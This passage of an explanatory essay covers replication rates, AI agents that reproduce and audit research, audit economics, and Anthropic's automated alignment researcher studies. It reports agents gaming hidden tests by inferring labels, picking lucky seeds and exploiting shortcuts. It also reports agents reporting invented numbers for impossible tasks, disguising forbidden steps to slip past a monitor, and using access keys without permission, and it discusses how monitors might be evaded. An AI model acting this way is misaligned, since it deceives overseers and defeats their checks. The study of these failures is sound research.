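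The best-known replication project, the Open Science Collaboration's from 2015, repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the replications did. The effects in the replications were on average about half as large as in the originals.

The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report its replications of 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. These found a significant effect in the original direction for 49% of the papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Small replication samples are a poor explanation for the failures, because the typical replication had a better than 99%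 chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported.

The 49% depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions, and the rates ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, which favors the original finding.

A replication rate shows how far to trust a literature, but it is a much weaker guide to p-hacking, because honest research also produces findings that don't replicate. Take the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. If researchers run one analysis per hypothesis and publish all their positive findings, a replication with near-perfect power will confirm about 65% of those findings. If they search through 20 independent analyses per hypothesis, it will confirm about 17%. SCORE's figure lies between the two, but both percentages depend on the share of hypotheses that are true.

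SCORE also tested reproduction. Miske and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers and found shared data for only 24%. They tested 143 papers, some with data rebuilt from public sources, and reproduced 54% precisely and 74% at least approximately. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) adds that the rate of precise reproduction was 77% when the authors had shared both data and code, and 11% when the team had to rebuild the dataset.

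For each of another 100 papers, at least five analysts reanalysed the same data in their own way. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time. The three kinds of check are only weakly related, so a journal can't use the easiest one in place of the others.

Human forecasters who read the papers predicted which findings would replicate, with 76% to 78% accuracy depending on the method. None of the three automated systems in the programme did so consistently, though they were built before today's models.

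### Code that runs and is still wrong

Reproduction rates are much higher at journals that require data and code. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reports a reproduction rate of 85% for 110 articles that the Institute for Replication checked, from 12 leading journals that all require authors to share their materials. But the institute also found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. Some were serious, such as large-scale duplication of observations or a label that assigned people to the wrong treatment group.

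Of 110 papers, 26 had errors in their code, according to Torres, who summarises Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code*, a World Bank team's post about who checks the code that agents write. About 16 papers failed to reproduce. Even if all of those contained errors, around ten others must have reproduced correctly from code with a mistake in it. The true number is probably higher, because most authors shared only cleaned data, and any mistakes made during cleaning would be invisible.

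When the Institute's teams varied the analyses, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. Teams with more coding experience found the results less robust. A report that finds no problems may therefore mean that the paper is sound or that the checker was inexperienced. A journal that lets authors choose their own checkers should expect them to choose inexperienced ones.

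The teams spent an average of 13 working days on each paper. No journal could spend that long on each of thousands of machine-written submissions, so most proposals for checking AI scientists rely on other AI systems.

### What agents can reproduce

Agents are now good at reproducing findings. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* assembled 221 tasks from 54 papers, such as finding the value of a coefficient. The researchers removed authors' names and other identifying details from the files. Apart from ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing, they kept only results that came out identically in three manual runs, so that the benchmark would measure the agents' ability rather than how reproducible social science is.

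Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, solved 93.4% of the tasks and got every task right for 78% of the papers. Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, managed 62.1% and 35.8%. Much of the gap came from tedious problems such as missing software packages and file paths that only worked on the author's computer. Claude Code fixed all of these, while Codex produced no answer for 18% of tasks. Both models are several versions old, so current agents probably do better.

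The best agent in 2024 scored 19% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, an earlier reproduction benchmark. In an experiment by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues with models of about that age, AI working with minimal human guidance succeeded 37% of the time. That rate is out of date. The experiment also found that human teams with AI assistance detected fewer major errors than teams without it, and this finding may still hold. A person who has watched an agent get the code to run may be less inclined to check it for mistakes.

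The ten impossible tasks are the most relevant to gaming, because an auditor has to be able to report that a result can't be reproduced. The confirmatory prompt described earlier made both agents less willing to do so. The table adds how they did with the paper and a neutral prompt:

| Correctly reported that the task was impossible | Data and code only | With the published paper | With the paper and a prompt to match its results |
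|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 63% | 70% |
| Codex | 100% | 90% | 60% |

When the agents failed, they filled the gaps with numbers from the paper itself. For Codex, the prompt to match the published results seems to be the cause. But Claude Code did no worse with that prompt than with the paper alone, so seeing the published results was enough to mislead it. The difference between 63% and 70% is only 19 versus 21 correct answers in 30 runs, three for each of ten tasks.

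An agent that knows which paper it is reproducing can also score well by recalling or inferring the published results. On the social science part of CORE-Bench, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when the files showed titles and authors. Without those details, Claude Code scored 89% and Codex 76%, which suggests that they had gotten some of their answers this way.

A journal should therefore not show a reproducing agent the numbers it is supposed to check. The agent could receive the data, the code and a description of each quantity, and an ordinary program could compare its output with the paper's numbers. But withholding the whole paper makes the code harder to run. Codex failed to run the code for 27% of papers without the paper and 6% with it, presumably because the paper describes how the files fit together. Blacking out the results and leaving the methods would keep most of the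 benefit of having the paper.

Some checks can be done without a language model. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) introduces a tool that looks for missing files, broken paths and values that the shared code never computes, then tries to reproduce the results. It runs on the user's own computer. Because it is ordinary code, it isn't biased toward the published answer, and persuasive writing in the paper can't change its results.

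### Machine-learning papers

Machine learning should be the easiest field in which to run work again, since the experiments are already programs, but the programs are often incomplete. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used an AI auditor to compare 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers with their code. Authors had released code for 87 of them, but there were only eight papers for which the auditor found the code behind every result it tried to trace.

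The auditor reported 609 discrepancies, typically seven per paper, mostly missing code or differences between what a paper described and what its program did. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged two wrong and another ten trivial. That is a very good record of accuracy, but the check didn't measure how many problems the auditor missed.

Writing the code from the paper's description alone is harder than running the author's version, and it counts as replication by the definitions here. PaperBench, released by OpenAI in 2025, tests whether agents can do this with papers from ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. The best agent scored 27%, against 41% for human experts. Those scores are for models from early 2025 and don't show how well current ones would do. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations ran hundreds of experiments without engineering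 trouble, so the main obstacle today is more likely to be that papers leave out necessary details, which even a better agent couldn't supply.

For a claim about a method, a replication should also go beyond the original benchmark to new models and datasets. Changing the random seeds is an easy first step. If the author reported 81.5%, the best of ten runs, three new runs that average 80% will reveal most of the inflation.

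### An audit that nobody could check

AI auditors have improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested them on economics papers with known errors. The best models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and about five in six by February 2026. In July 2026 one model reached 99% on papers with a single error.

These tools are capable enough that anyone can audit a career's worth of research. In late October 2026, an anonymous author audited the work of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, Berkeley economists known for their research on inequality and taxing the rich. *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* covers 138 papers. One agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 and another on GPT-6 Astra examined each paper separately, and a third agent tried to refute their criticisms and graded those that survived. The audit's website lists 2,035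 problems and describes 147 as serious enough to change a headline number. It also says that 97% of the larger errors with a clear direction overstate the paper's claim.

The economist Tyler Cowen publicised the audit on October 28 and, in a blog post with the same title, called for a "radical revaluation" of the work (Cowen, 2026). Zucman replied that other researchers had scrutinised it for years and that its code and data were public. Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, points out that the auditor had shared neither code nor data. Kelkar, a Berkeley colleague of both economists, also quotes the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who is hopeful about AI replication in general but thinks the withheld materials were reason enough to ignore this audit.

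Pielke's rule is a good one for the totals, which readers have to take on trust. An audit's author can cherry-pick like any other researcher, and readers can't tell what instructions the agents had, how many versions the author tried, or whether the author audited other economists first and published the worst result.

The 97% could mean that Saez and Zucman's mistakes tend to favour their conclusions, or it could result from how the audit was done. The third agent graded problems by how far they undermined each paper's headline claim, and an auditor looking for weaknesses will find fewer errors that make a claim too modest. Running the same agents on papers by economists who reach the opposite conclusions would help to separate these explanations, but the audit did not include that comparison.

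Raw counts mean even less without a comparison. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes The Economist on a check by Refine, a firm that verifies research, of 100 random papers from the top five economics journals. Refine flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, while the anonymous audit lists about 15. But Refine found a grave error in only one paper in ten, while the audit claims at least one serious problem in 69%. The two used different methods and standards of seriousness, so neither comparison is conclusive.

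However, readers can check some of the individual criticisms without the auditor's files. One is that a paper on a British wealth tax assumed that people worth over £100 million already pay 0.2% of their wealth in income tax, when the study it cites gives a figure of 1.2% for those worth up to £1 billion. According to the audit, the tax would raise £8 billion instead of £10 billion with the cited figures. Anyone with both documents can check this. Other entries are disagreements about method, such as whether shareholders bear the whole of the corporate tax, and it is unfair to the authors to call them errors. Ignoring the whole audit would be excessive, but nobody should repeat its totals.

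Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) show a better way to do this in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*. They released their workflow as open source and ran it on 4,452 replication packages from five journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, about 78%. That gives readers a baseline, since a flag alone doesn't set an author apart from most of the profession. Iversen and colleagues' auditor also cites the exact lines of code and text behind each finding, and about half of its findings come with a test that readers can run.

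The same standards should apply when the papers come from an AI scientist. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI verifier on 1,000 papers from their own automated system and, according to The Economist, found a severe error in 842 and at least one error in every paper. Developers deserve credit for publishing figures like these about their own product, but a developer who reports a low error rate should have to release the verifier, its instructions and its full output.

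### How often to audit

Every audit costs money, and replicating a study with new data can cost as much as the original. A journal can save money by auditing a random sample of papers and penalising the authors it catches.

Let a be the probability that the journal audits a paper, and d the probability that an audit detects gaming when there is some. Gaming then has a probability ad of being exposed. Let g be what the author gains from undetected gaming, and L the penalty on top of losing that gain. The expected profit from gaming is

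(1 − ad)g − adL.

This is negative, and gaming stops paying, when

ad > g / (g + L).

If the penalty is four times the gain, the threshold is 20%, so an audit that detects 80% of gaming has to cover more than 25% of papers. If the penalty equals the gain, the threshold is 50%, and the same audit has to cover more than 62.5%. If the only penalty is losing the gain, the threshold is 100%, so gaming has a positive expected gain unless detection is certain.

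The formula also shows why the kind of audit matters more than the number of audits. Re-running the code detects almost no p-hacking, so d is close to zero, and even auditing every paper this way would not deter p-hacking.

False alarms make the sums worse. If an audit wrongly flags an honest paper with probability f, and the journal punishes that author too, honesty itself has an expected cost of afL. Gaming then stops paying only when

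a > g / (dg + (d − f)L).

Luo and colleagues' auditor caught 78% of flawed projects when it had logs and code, but it also flagged 30% of sound ones. If the penalty were four times the gain from cheating, the journal would have to audit 37% of papers to deter it, compared with 26% if the auditor never flagged sound work. Honest authors would lose an average of 0.44g per paper to false flags, nearly half of what a successful cheat gains. A person should confirm each flag before the journal punishes anyone.

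For the same reason, a failed replication should not trigger a penalty. About half of SCORE's papers failed to replicate, and some of those authors were surely unlucky. Penalties make sense for things an author controls, such as a number that no code produces or a run missing from the log. A failed replication should reduce confidence in the finding, which is enough punishment for most researchers.

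Random audits work better against mass production if one detection affects everything the operator has submitted. Suppose ad is 5% and the penalty is again four times the gain from one paper. An operator with 50 gamed papers who loses only the papers that the journal catches can expect a profit of 37.5g. If a single detection voids all 50 gains and brings one penalty, the expected profit falls to about 0.2g, because the probability of at least one detection is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Under this rule, expected profit peaks at 4.8g, with about 15 papers. The rule therefore removes the reward for mass production at this audit rate, but gaming on a smaller scale is still profitable. To enforce it, the journal has to know who the operator is, because someone who submits each paper under a different name would again lose only the papers that are caught.

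The journal should also collect the data, code and logs before it draws the sample. Otherwise an author can wait to see which papers the journal picks and tidy up the files for only those.

### Who feels the penalty

The calculation assumes someone who wants the gain and fears the penalty. That describes the company or researcher operating an AI scientist, who can lose money, reputation or the right to submit. The agent has none of these to lose, and it normally starts each project with no memory of the last one. Fining the operator therefore changes the agent's behavior only if the operator acts to correct it.

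The operator can change the prompt, check the work before submission, or replace the agent. This is a reason to hold operators responsible even for gaming they didn't ask for. If operators could escape the penalty by pleading ignorance, they would have a reason not to look at the logs.

The developer can change the agent only by building the audits into training or selection. In training, g becomes the extra reward that gaming earns from a reviewer, and L becomes the reward that the developer deducts after a failed audit. The same inequality then gives a rough condition for when training will stop favouring gaming. In selection, the developer discards versions of the agent whose papers fail the audits.

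Both methods act only on what the audit detects. Suppose a developer audits half of an agent's papers by re-running their code, and deducts four times the gain when the audit detects cheating. At that penalty, cheating stops paying off once the chance of being caught exceeds 20%. If the audit detects 90% of invented numbers and 5% of p-hacking, the chance of being caught is 45% for inventing numbers and 2.5% for p-hacking. Training would discourage invention but continue to reward p-hacking. Re-running the code would reproduce the agent's results more reliably than before, but the results would be no more likely to replicate on new data. A developer who trains on one kind of audit therefore needs a second kind, such as replication on new data, that is kept out of training and used only to check whether the agent has improved.

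## Scoring safety research by hidden tests

A developer can test what the agents built instead of judging their paper. The developer gives them a problem with a measurable answer and scores each solution on a held-out test, so persuasive writing cannot affect the score. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies that used this method to evaluate alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Anthropic calls the agents that do this research automated alignment researchers (AARs).

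### Learning from a weak teacher

The first study, from April 2026, is about weak-to-strong supervision. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with feedback that is often wrong. Researchers simulate this by training a strong model on feedback from a weaker one, and they look for training methods that make the strong model perform much better than the weak one.

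In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher and a student about eight times its size. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot answers was better. The teacher labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and the agents had to find the best way to train the student from those labels.

Their score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

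PGR = (A − A_weak) / (A_ceiling − A_weak).

A is the student's accuracy after training with the agents' method, A_weak is the teacher's accuracy, and A_ceiling is the same student's accuracy after training on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it is as accurate as if it had trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right and the student would get 80% right after training on correct labels. If the student gets 70% right with the agents' method, its PGR is 0.5.

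Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison is uneven because the agents had more hours than the two researchers and could start from the researchers' code. But the agents cost $22 an hour, so a developer who wants results may not care. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives a more important caveat: the company deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, whereas most alignment problems have no single score to maximise.

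### Hacks that nobody predicted

Wen and colleagues removed the test labels from the agents' computers. An agent could send predictions to a remote server any number of times, and the server returned only a PGR. The researchers also tried to remove exploitable patterns from the data, but the agents still gamed the score in several ways.

Some agents found shortcuts in the data. In the maths task, the student had to judge whether an answer was correct. One agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. In the coding task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models were right more often.

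Other agents selected runs that scored well by chance. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

Agents also worked out test labels from the scores by changing a prediction and seeing whether the PGR rose. In the coding task, some wrote tests and ran the programs to see which programs worked.

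None of the authors had predicted these hacks, and the agents found new ones after the authors patched the environment. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries.

Running a program is a good way to find out whether it works, and it counts as a hack here only because the study was about learning from a weak teacher. A hidden test measures whether the answers are right, not how the agent got them, so it can't detect this kind of hack. The researchers also included a second test set with different kinds of questions, but it didn't expose the shortcuts in maths and coding because the same patterns held in that set. So they used the chat task, which was harder to hack, for the main experiment.

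Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the hacks only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and used the same hacks. Each submission reveals a lot when the score is precise. If the test has 1,000 examples and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 percentage points, one more correct answer raises the PGR by 0.005, which is easy to see. An agent can also find a shortcut by studying the training data, without submitting anything.

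The inferred labels probably explain little of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. Agents targeted the five examples they were least sure of, which could add at most 0.025 in this illustration. Selecting lucky runs is a bigger worry, because an agent can do it indefinitely. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring essentially turned their test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is better read as the result of a search than as a score on unseen data.

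### Trying the methods elsewhere

The researchers then tried two of the agents' best methods from the chat task on maths and coding. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. One method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The other reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on coding. It relied on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at coding.

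This was a better test than the original score because the agents had not developed these methods on either task. It also shows why one new dataset is not enough, since both methods would have looked like general discoveries if they had been tested only on maths.

Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using its real training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the one Wen and colleagues describe testing had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the results vanished in production. That is a little harsh for a single attempt with one method, and the researchers suspect they extracted the production model's own judgements poorly. Still, nobody has shown that the 0.97 result holds outside two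 small models.

### Why a hidden test wears out

An agent's first score on a hidden test is a fair estimate of its model's accuracy, but the second may not be, because by then the agent has adjusted its work in response to the first.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates how repeated submissions can raise a score on a hidden test without any knowledge of the problem. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no labels and someone submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. The best list will score about 52.6%. But a submitter who sees every score can discard the lists that scored below 50% and combine the rest by majority vote on each label. Each remaining list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, the combined list will score about 61%, although it would score 50% on any other data.

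If k models are fixed in advance and scored on n test examples, picking the best one inflates the score by an amount that grows roughly like √(log k / n). When earlier scores shape later submissions, the inflation can grow much faster, like √(k / n).

A researcher can overfit to a hidden test without trying to game it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables of pure noise. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out data was over 63%, though its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst had used the held-out data to choose the variables, so it was no longer an independent test of the classifier.

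### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's solution is to reveal a new score only when it clearly beats the best one so far. The organiser chooses a step size, η. If the error of a new submission is lower than the displayed error by more than η, the server rounds the new error to the nearest multiple of η and displays it. Otherwise, it repeats the old figure. With a step of one percentage point, a series of submissions might go like this:

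| Submission | Actual error on the hidden test | Error displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.7% | 29% |
| 4 | 28.3% | 29% |
| 5 | 27.4% | 27% |

The agent doesn't find out when one submission is slightly better than another, and the voting trick and the selection of lucky seeds both depend on these small differences. Inferring labels also becomes much harder. On a test with 1,000 examples, a submission needs more than ten extra correct answers to change the displayed score, unless the agent's score is already close to the next step.

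The method works because the displayed error can fall only a limited number of times. Even an agent that makes thousands of submissions therefore sees one of relatively few possible score histories, and a statistician can allow for all of them at once. Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n hidden test examples, the error in the best displayed score is at most of the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), however the participant chooses submissions. This bound depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, so a thousand extra attempts raise it only slightly.

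Another version of the Ladder sets the step automatically from the variation in the data. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it stops gaming comes from the random-guess attack, which barely moved its scores.

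When an analyst asks about a model, Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout compares the model's average result on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more results. In the pure-noise experiment, this method prevented the false 63% result.

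The program can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses, which *The Generic Holdout* (2018) puts at roughly the square of the number of held-out examples. Most honest questions use none of this budget, so the program can answer an enormous number of them. An agent that constantly overfits will use up the budget sooner, and it seems reasonable to stop giving it scores then.

### Telling agents less

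In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tried an even stricter version of the Ladder on research agents running on Claude. After each submission, the agent learned only whether it had beaten its previous best. Across eight datasets, from census records to language modelling, the agents did at least as well as they did when they saw full scores.

This version has a guarantee that is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent may make at most T submissions to a test of n examples. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the number of ways the first j improvements can fall among the submissions is at most

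N_j = (T − 1 choose j − 1).

With probability at least 1 − δ_j, the accuracy reported for the jth improvement is then within

ε_j = √(ln(2N_j / δ_j) / (2n))

of the truth. With 50 submissions, 5,000 examples and a total error probability of 5% spread over seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first and 4.7 for the seventh. There are about 14 million possible histories by then, but the formula takes their logarithm, so the margin only doubles.

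Ordinary agents may not need such strict treatment. Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting when agents received full scores and a neutral prompt. Overfitting became common when they gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In that setup, results at 38 of 102 checkpoints were more than 10% better on the validation data than on data the agents had never used.

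*AIRA_2* (2026) is more pessimistic and argues that using the same data to guide a search and choose its winner inevitably leads to overfitting as the search gets longer. It cites an earlier experiment in which agents entered machine-learning competitions. Choosing their final submissions by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. But that gain overstates the problem, because choosing by test score also favors submissions that scored well on the test by chance.

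Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect the overfitting. They had one agent describe a method in a very short prompt, typically 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a fresh agent rebuild the method from the prompt and the training data. A sound method still performs well when rebuilt, because a competent agent needs only a few words, such as the type of model and the training schedule. A method that relies on memorised quirks of the validation data loses its advantage, because the quirks don't fit in the prompt. The check caught all the exploitative checkpoints and cleared 91% of the honest ones.

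It would not have caught the shortcut in Anthropic's maths task, though, because "pick the most common answer" is only five words long. The Ladder would have accepted the shortcut too, because the shortcut does produce correct answers. These methods protect the accuracy of a score, but someone still has to decide whether the score measures the right thing.

### Ten alignment failures

In Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried to make the score harder to game. They asked agents to fix ten common faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), revealing private information, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick (jailbreaks).

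For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested each one on a small open model, using about 30 minutes on one processor. They proposed 1,601 methods in total.

Each method's score combined three to five benchmarks for the same fault. On each benchmark b, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

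closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the m results together and takes the mth root. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If it makes no progress on one of them, its score is zero. An agent therefore can't win by exploiting one easy benchmark.

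The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and a separate program tested it and returned only totals. This prevented the agents from gaming the test by changing one prediction at a time. For each fault, one further benchmark was hidden under a user account that the agents could not read, and the agents' instructions did not name that benchmark.

Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, without results. The system later published this text unchanged, so the agent couldn't invent a better rationale after seeing the results. This resembles preregistration, but it doesn't limit how many methods an agent tries, and the best result still wins on the leaderboard.

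An AI monitor then read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied answers from a more capable model. Another monitor checked that the code matched the description. Any later edit to the code required new approval. *PostTrainBench* (2026) shows why such rules are needed. Agents with a similar task sometimes trained on the test set, downloaded models that someone else had already tuned, or found access keys and used them without permission.

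The rules also matter because the benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web. File permissions protected the copy on Anthropic's computers, but only the monitors could stop an agent from getting the examples online.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. If the methods had no effect and each result were a coin toss, that would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

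### The capability check

A method could easily make a model safer by making it useless, so the researchers also tested each model's general knowledge, school mathematics and ability to follow detailed instructions. They disqualified a method if the confidence interval for any of these scores fell entirely below the untrained model's.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this check was lenient. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a method failed only if a score fell by about 11 to 13 percentage points or more. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop is within its margin of error, but a drop in all ten models is hard to attribute to chance. The study's claim that the methods preserved general capability is therefore too strong. Its appendix more accurately describes the check as ruling out a collapse.

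A larger test set would fix this with little extra effort. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so with four times as many questions, the check could detect drops about half as large.

### Audits of behaviour

The researchers also tested the selected models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. An AI judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The selected methods made models safer in almost every comparison.

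Petri was a cleaner test here than the hidden benchmark because nobody had used Petri to select methods. For each fault, Chen and colleagues had chosen whichever of the leading methods did best on the hidden benchmark, so that benchmark had served as a validation set.

They also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two of the faults. Lower scores are safer:

| | Deception | Prompt injection |
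|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest-ranked method with a positive score | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a document or web page that a model reads. For both faults, moving from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle made the model much safer, but moving from the middle to the top made little difference. The exact pattern is uncertain because there were only four methods per fault. The small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. A developer who sees this pattern should still stop rewarding agents for small gains at the top of the leaderboard, because they may only reflect a better fit to the benchmarks.

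The lowest-ranked deception method had a slightly positive benchmark score but was worse than no training, so a positive score alone is not enough reason to use a method.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is more encouraging than the earlier failure with Claude Sonnet 4, but the agent was optimising the Petri score itself this time, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

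### The comparison with people

As a human baseline, 28 researchers with AI safety experience proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours for each. On all seven faults, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try again after seeing each score. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it is partly due to luck.

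Anthropic's summary makes the difference between agents and people look larger by comparing unlike averages. On deception, it reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the first figure averages the winning methods from several runs, while the second averages all six human proposals. The same summary puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. A fairer experiment would give people and agents the same number of scored attempts, then compare their chosen methods on a new test.

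### The cheating that the monitor found

After each run, AI models read the full record of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and looked for cheating. They flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Some cases fell into more than one category:

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Submitting the same method again in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Making training data that imitated a benchmark's format | 10 |
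| Disguising a forbidden step to get past the reviewing monitor | 8 |

One agent justified resubmitting by calling the score "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". It was right that chance alone could raise the score. A developer could remove most of the incentive to resubmit by scoring the leading methods several more times before choosing a winner, or by using the Ladder so that a slightly luckier score doesn't count.

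Only one of the 39 flagged methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The study didn't report any of the 39 as its method for a fault. This is only weakly reassuring, because ten methods drawn at random from the 1,601 would have had about a 78% chance of including none of the flagged ones, and because the researchers excluded the cheating they found.

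The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and nobody knows how much it missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its reasoning, but says future models might not.

### Which safeguards did the work

Using several benchmarks made a clear difference. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two of the study's other benchmarks for the same fault, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on the second. Yet it closed 69.4% on the main study's hidden benchmark. A developer who relied only on that hidden test would have approved a method that failed on two other benchmarks.

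Chen and colleagues repeated this with jailbreaks, using three teams that each had a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the three it had not seen was close to zero.

A check for excessive refusals was at least as important. The easiest way to make a model look safe is to train it to refuse more requests, including harmless ones, but this makes it less useful. In a week-long run on a larger open model, the agents worked on ten safety problems together, and the researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original. The highest-scoring version closed 48% of the gap by the study's combined measure but failed this check. The best version to pass it closed 22%.

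The evidence for the monitors is much weaker. They caught some rule-breaking, but Chen and colleagues did not plant known violations to see how many the monitors would miss. The reviewing monitor, the agents and the model that confirmed suspected cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots. The protection of the hidden data is also largely untested, because none of the confirmed cheating involved reading it.

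Chen and colleagues say that their agents were "not strongly trying to evade detection". The first study's agents were inventive, but the researchers were still able to find out what they were doing. Neither study therefore shows what would happen with an agent that conceals its reasoning, spreads a forbidden step across several innocent-looking pieces of code, or tampers with the scoring program.

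Researchers could directly measure how well monitors catch cheating by telling some agents to win with a forbidden method and avoid detection, mixing their submissions with honest ones, and counting how many of the dishonest ones the monitors miss. The result would depend on how well the agents cheat, so developers would have to repeat the test with each more capable model.

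## Safety research that no test can score

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked on problems that came with a score, but many of the most important questions in AI safety don't have one. Before a company releases a more capable model, it wants to know whether the model would turn against people if it had a real chance of succeeding. The company can't test this directly, because doing so would give the model that chance. Someone has to judge from indirect evidence.

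Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that handing this research to AI agents could produce safety assessments that look convincing but are disastrously wrong. Their argument doesn't depend on scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a hidden goal. They assume that the agents simply do research the way their training taught them.

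### Tasks that people judge badly

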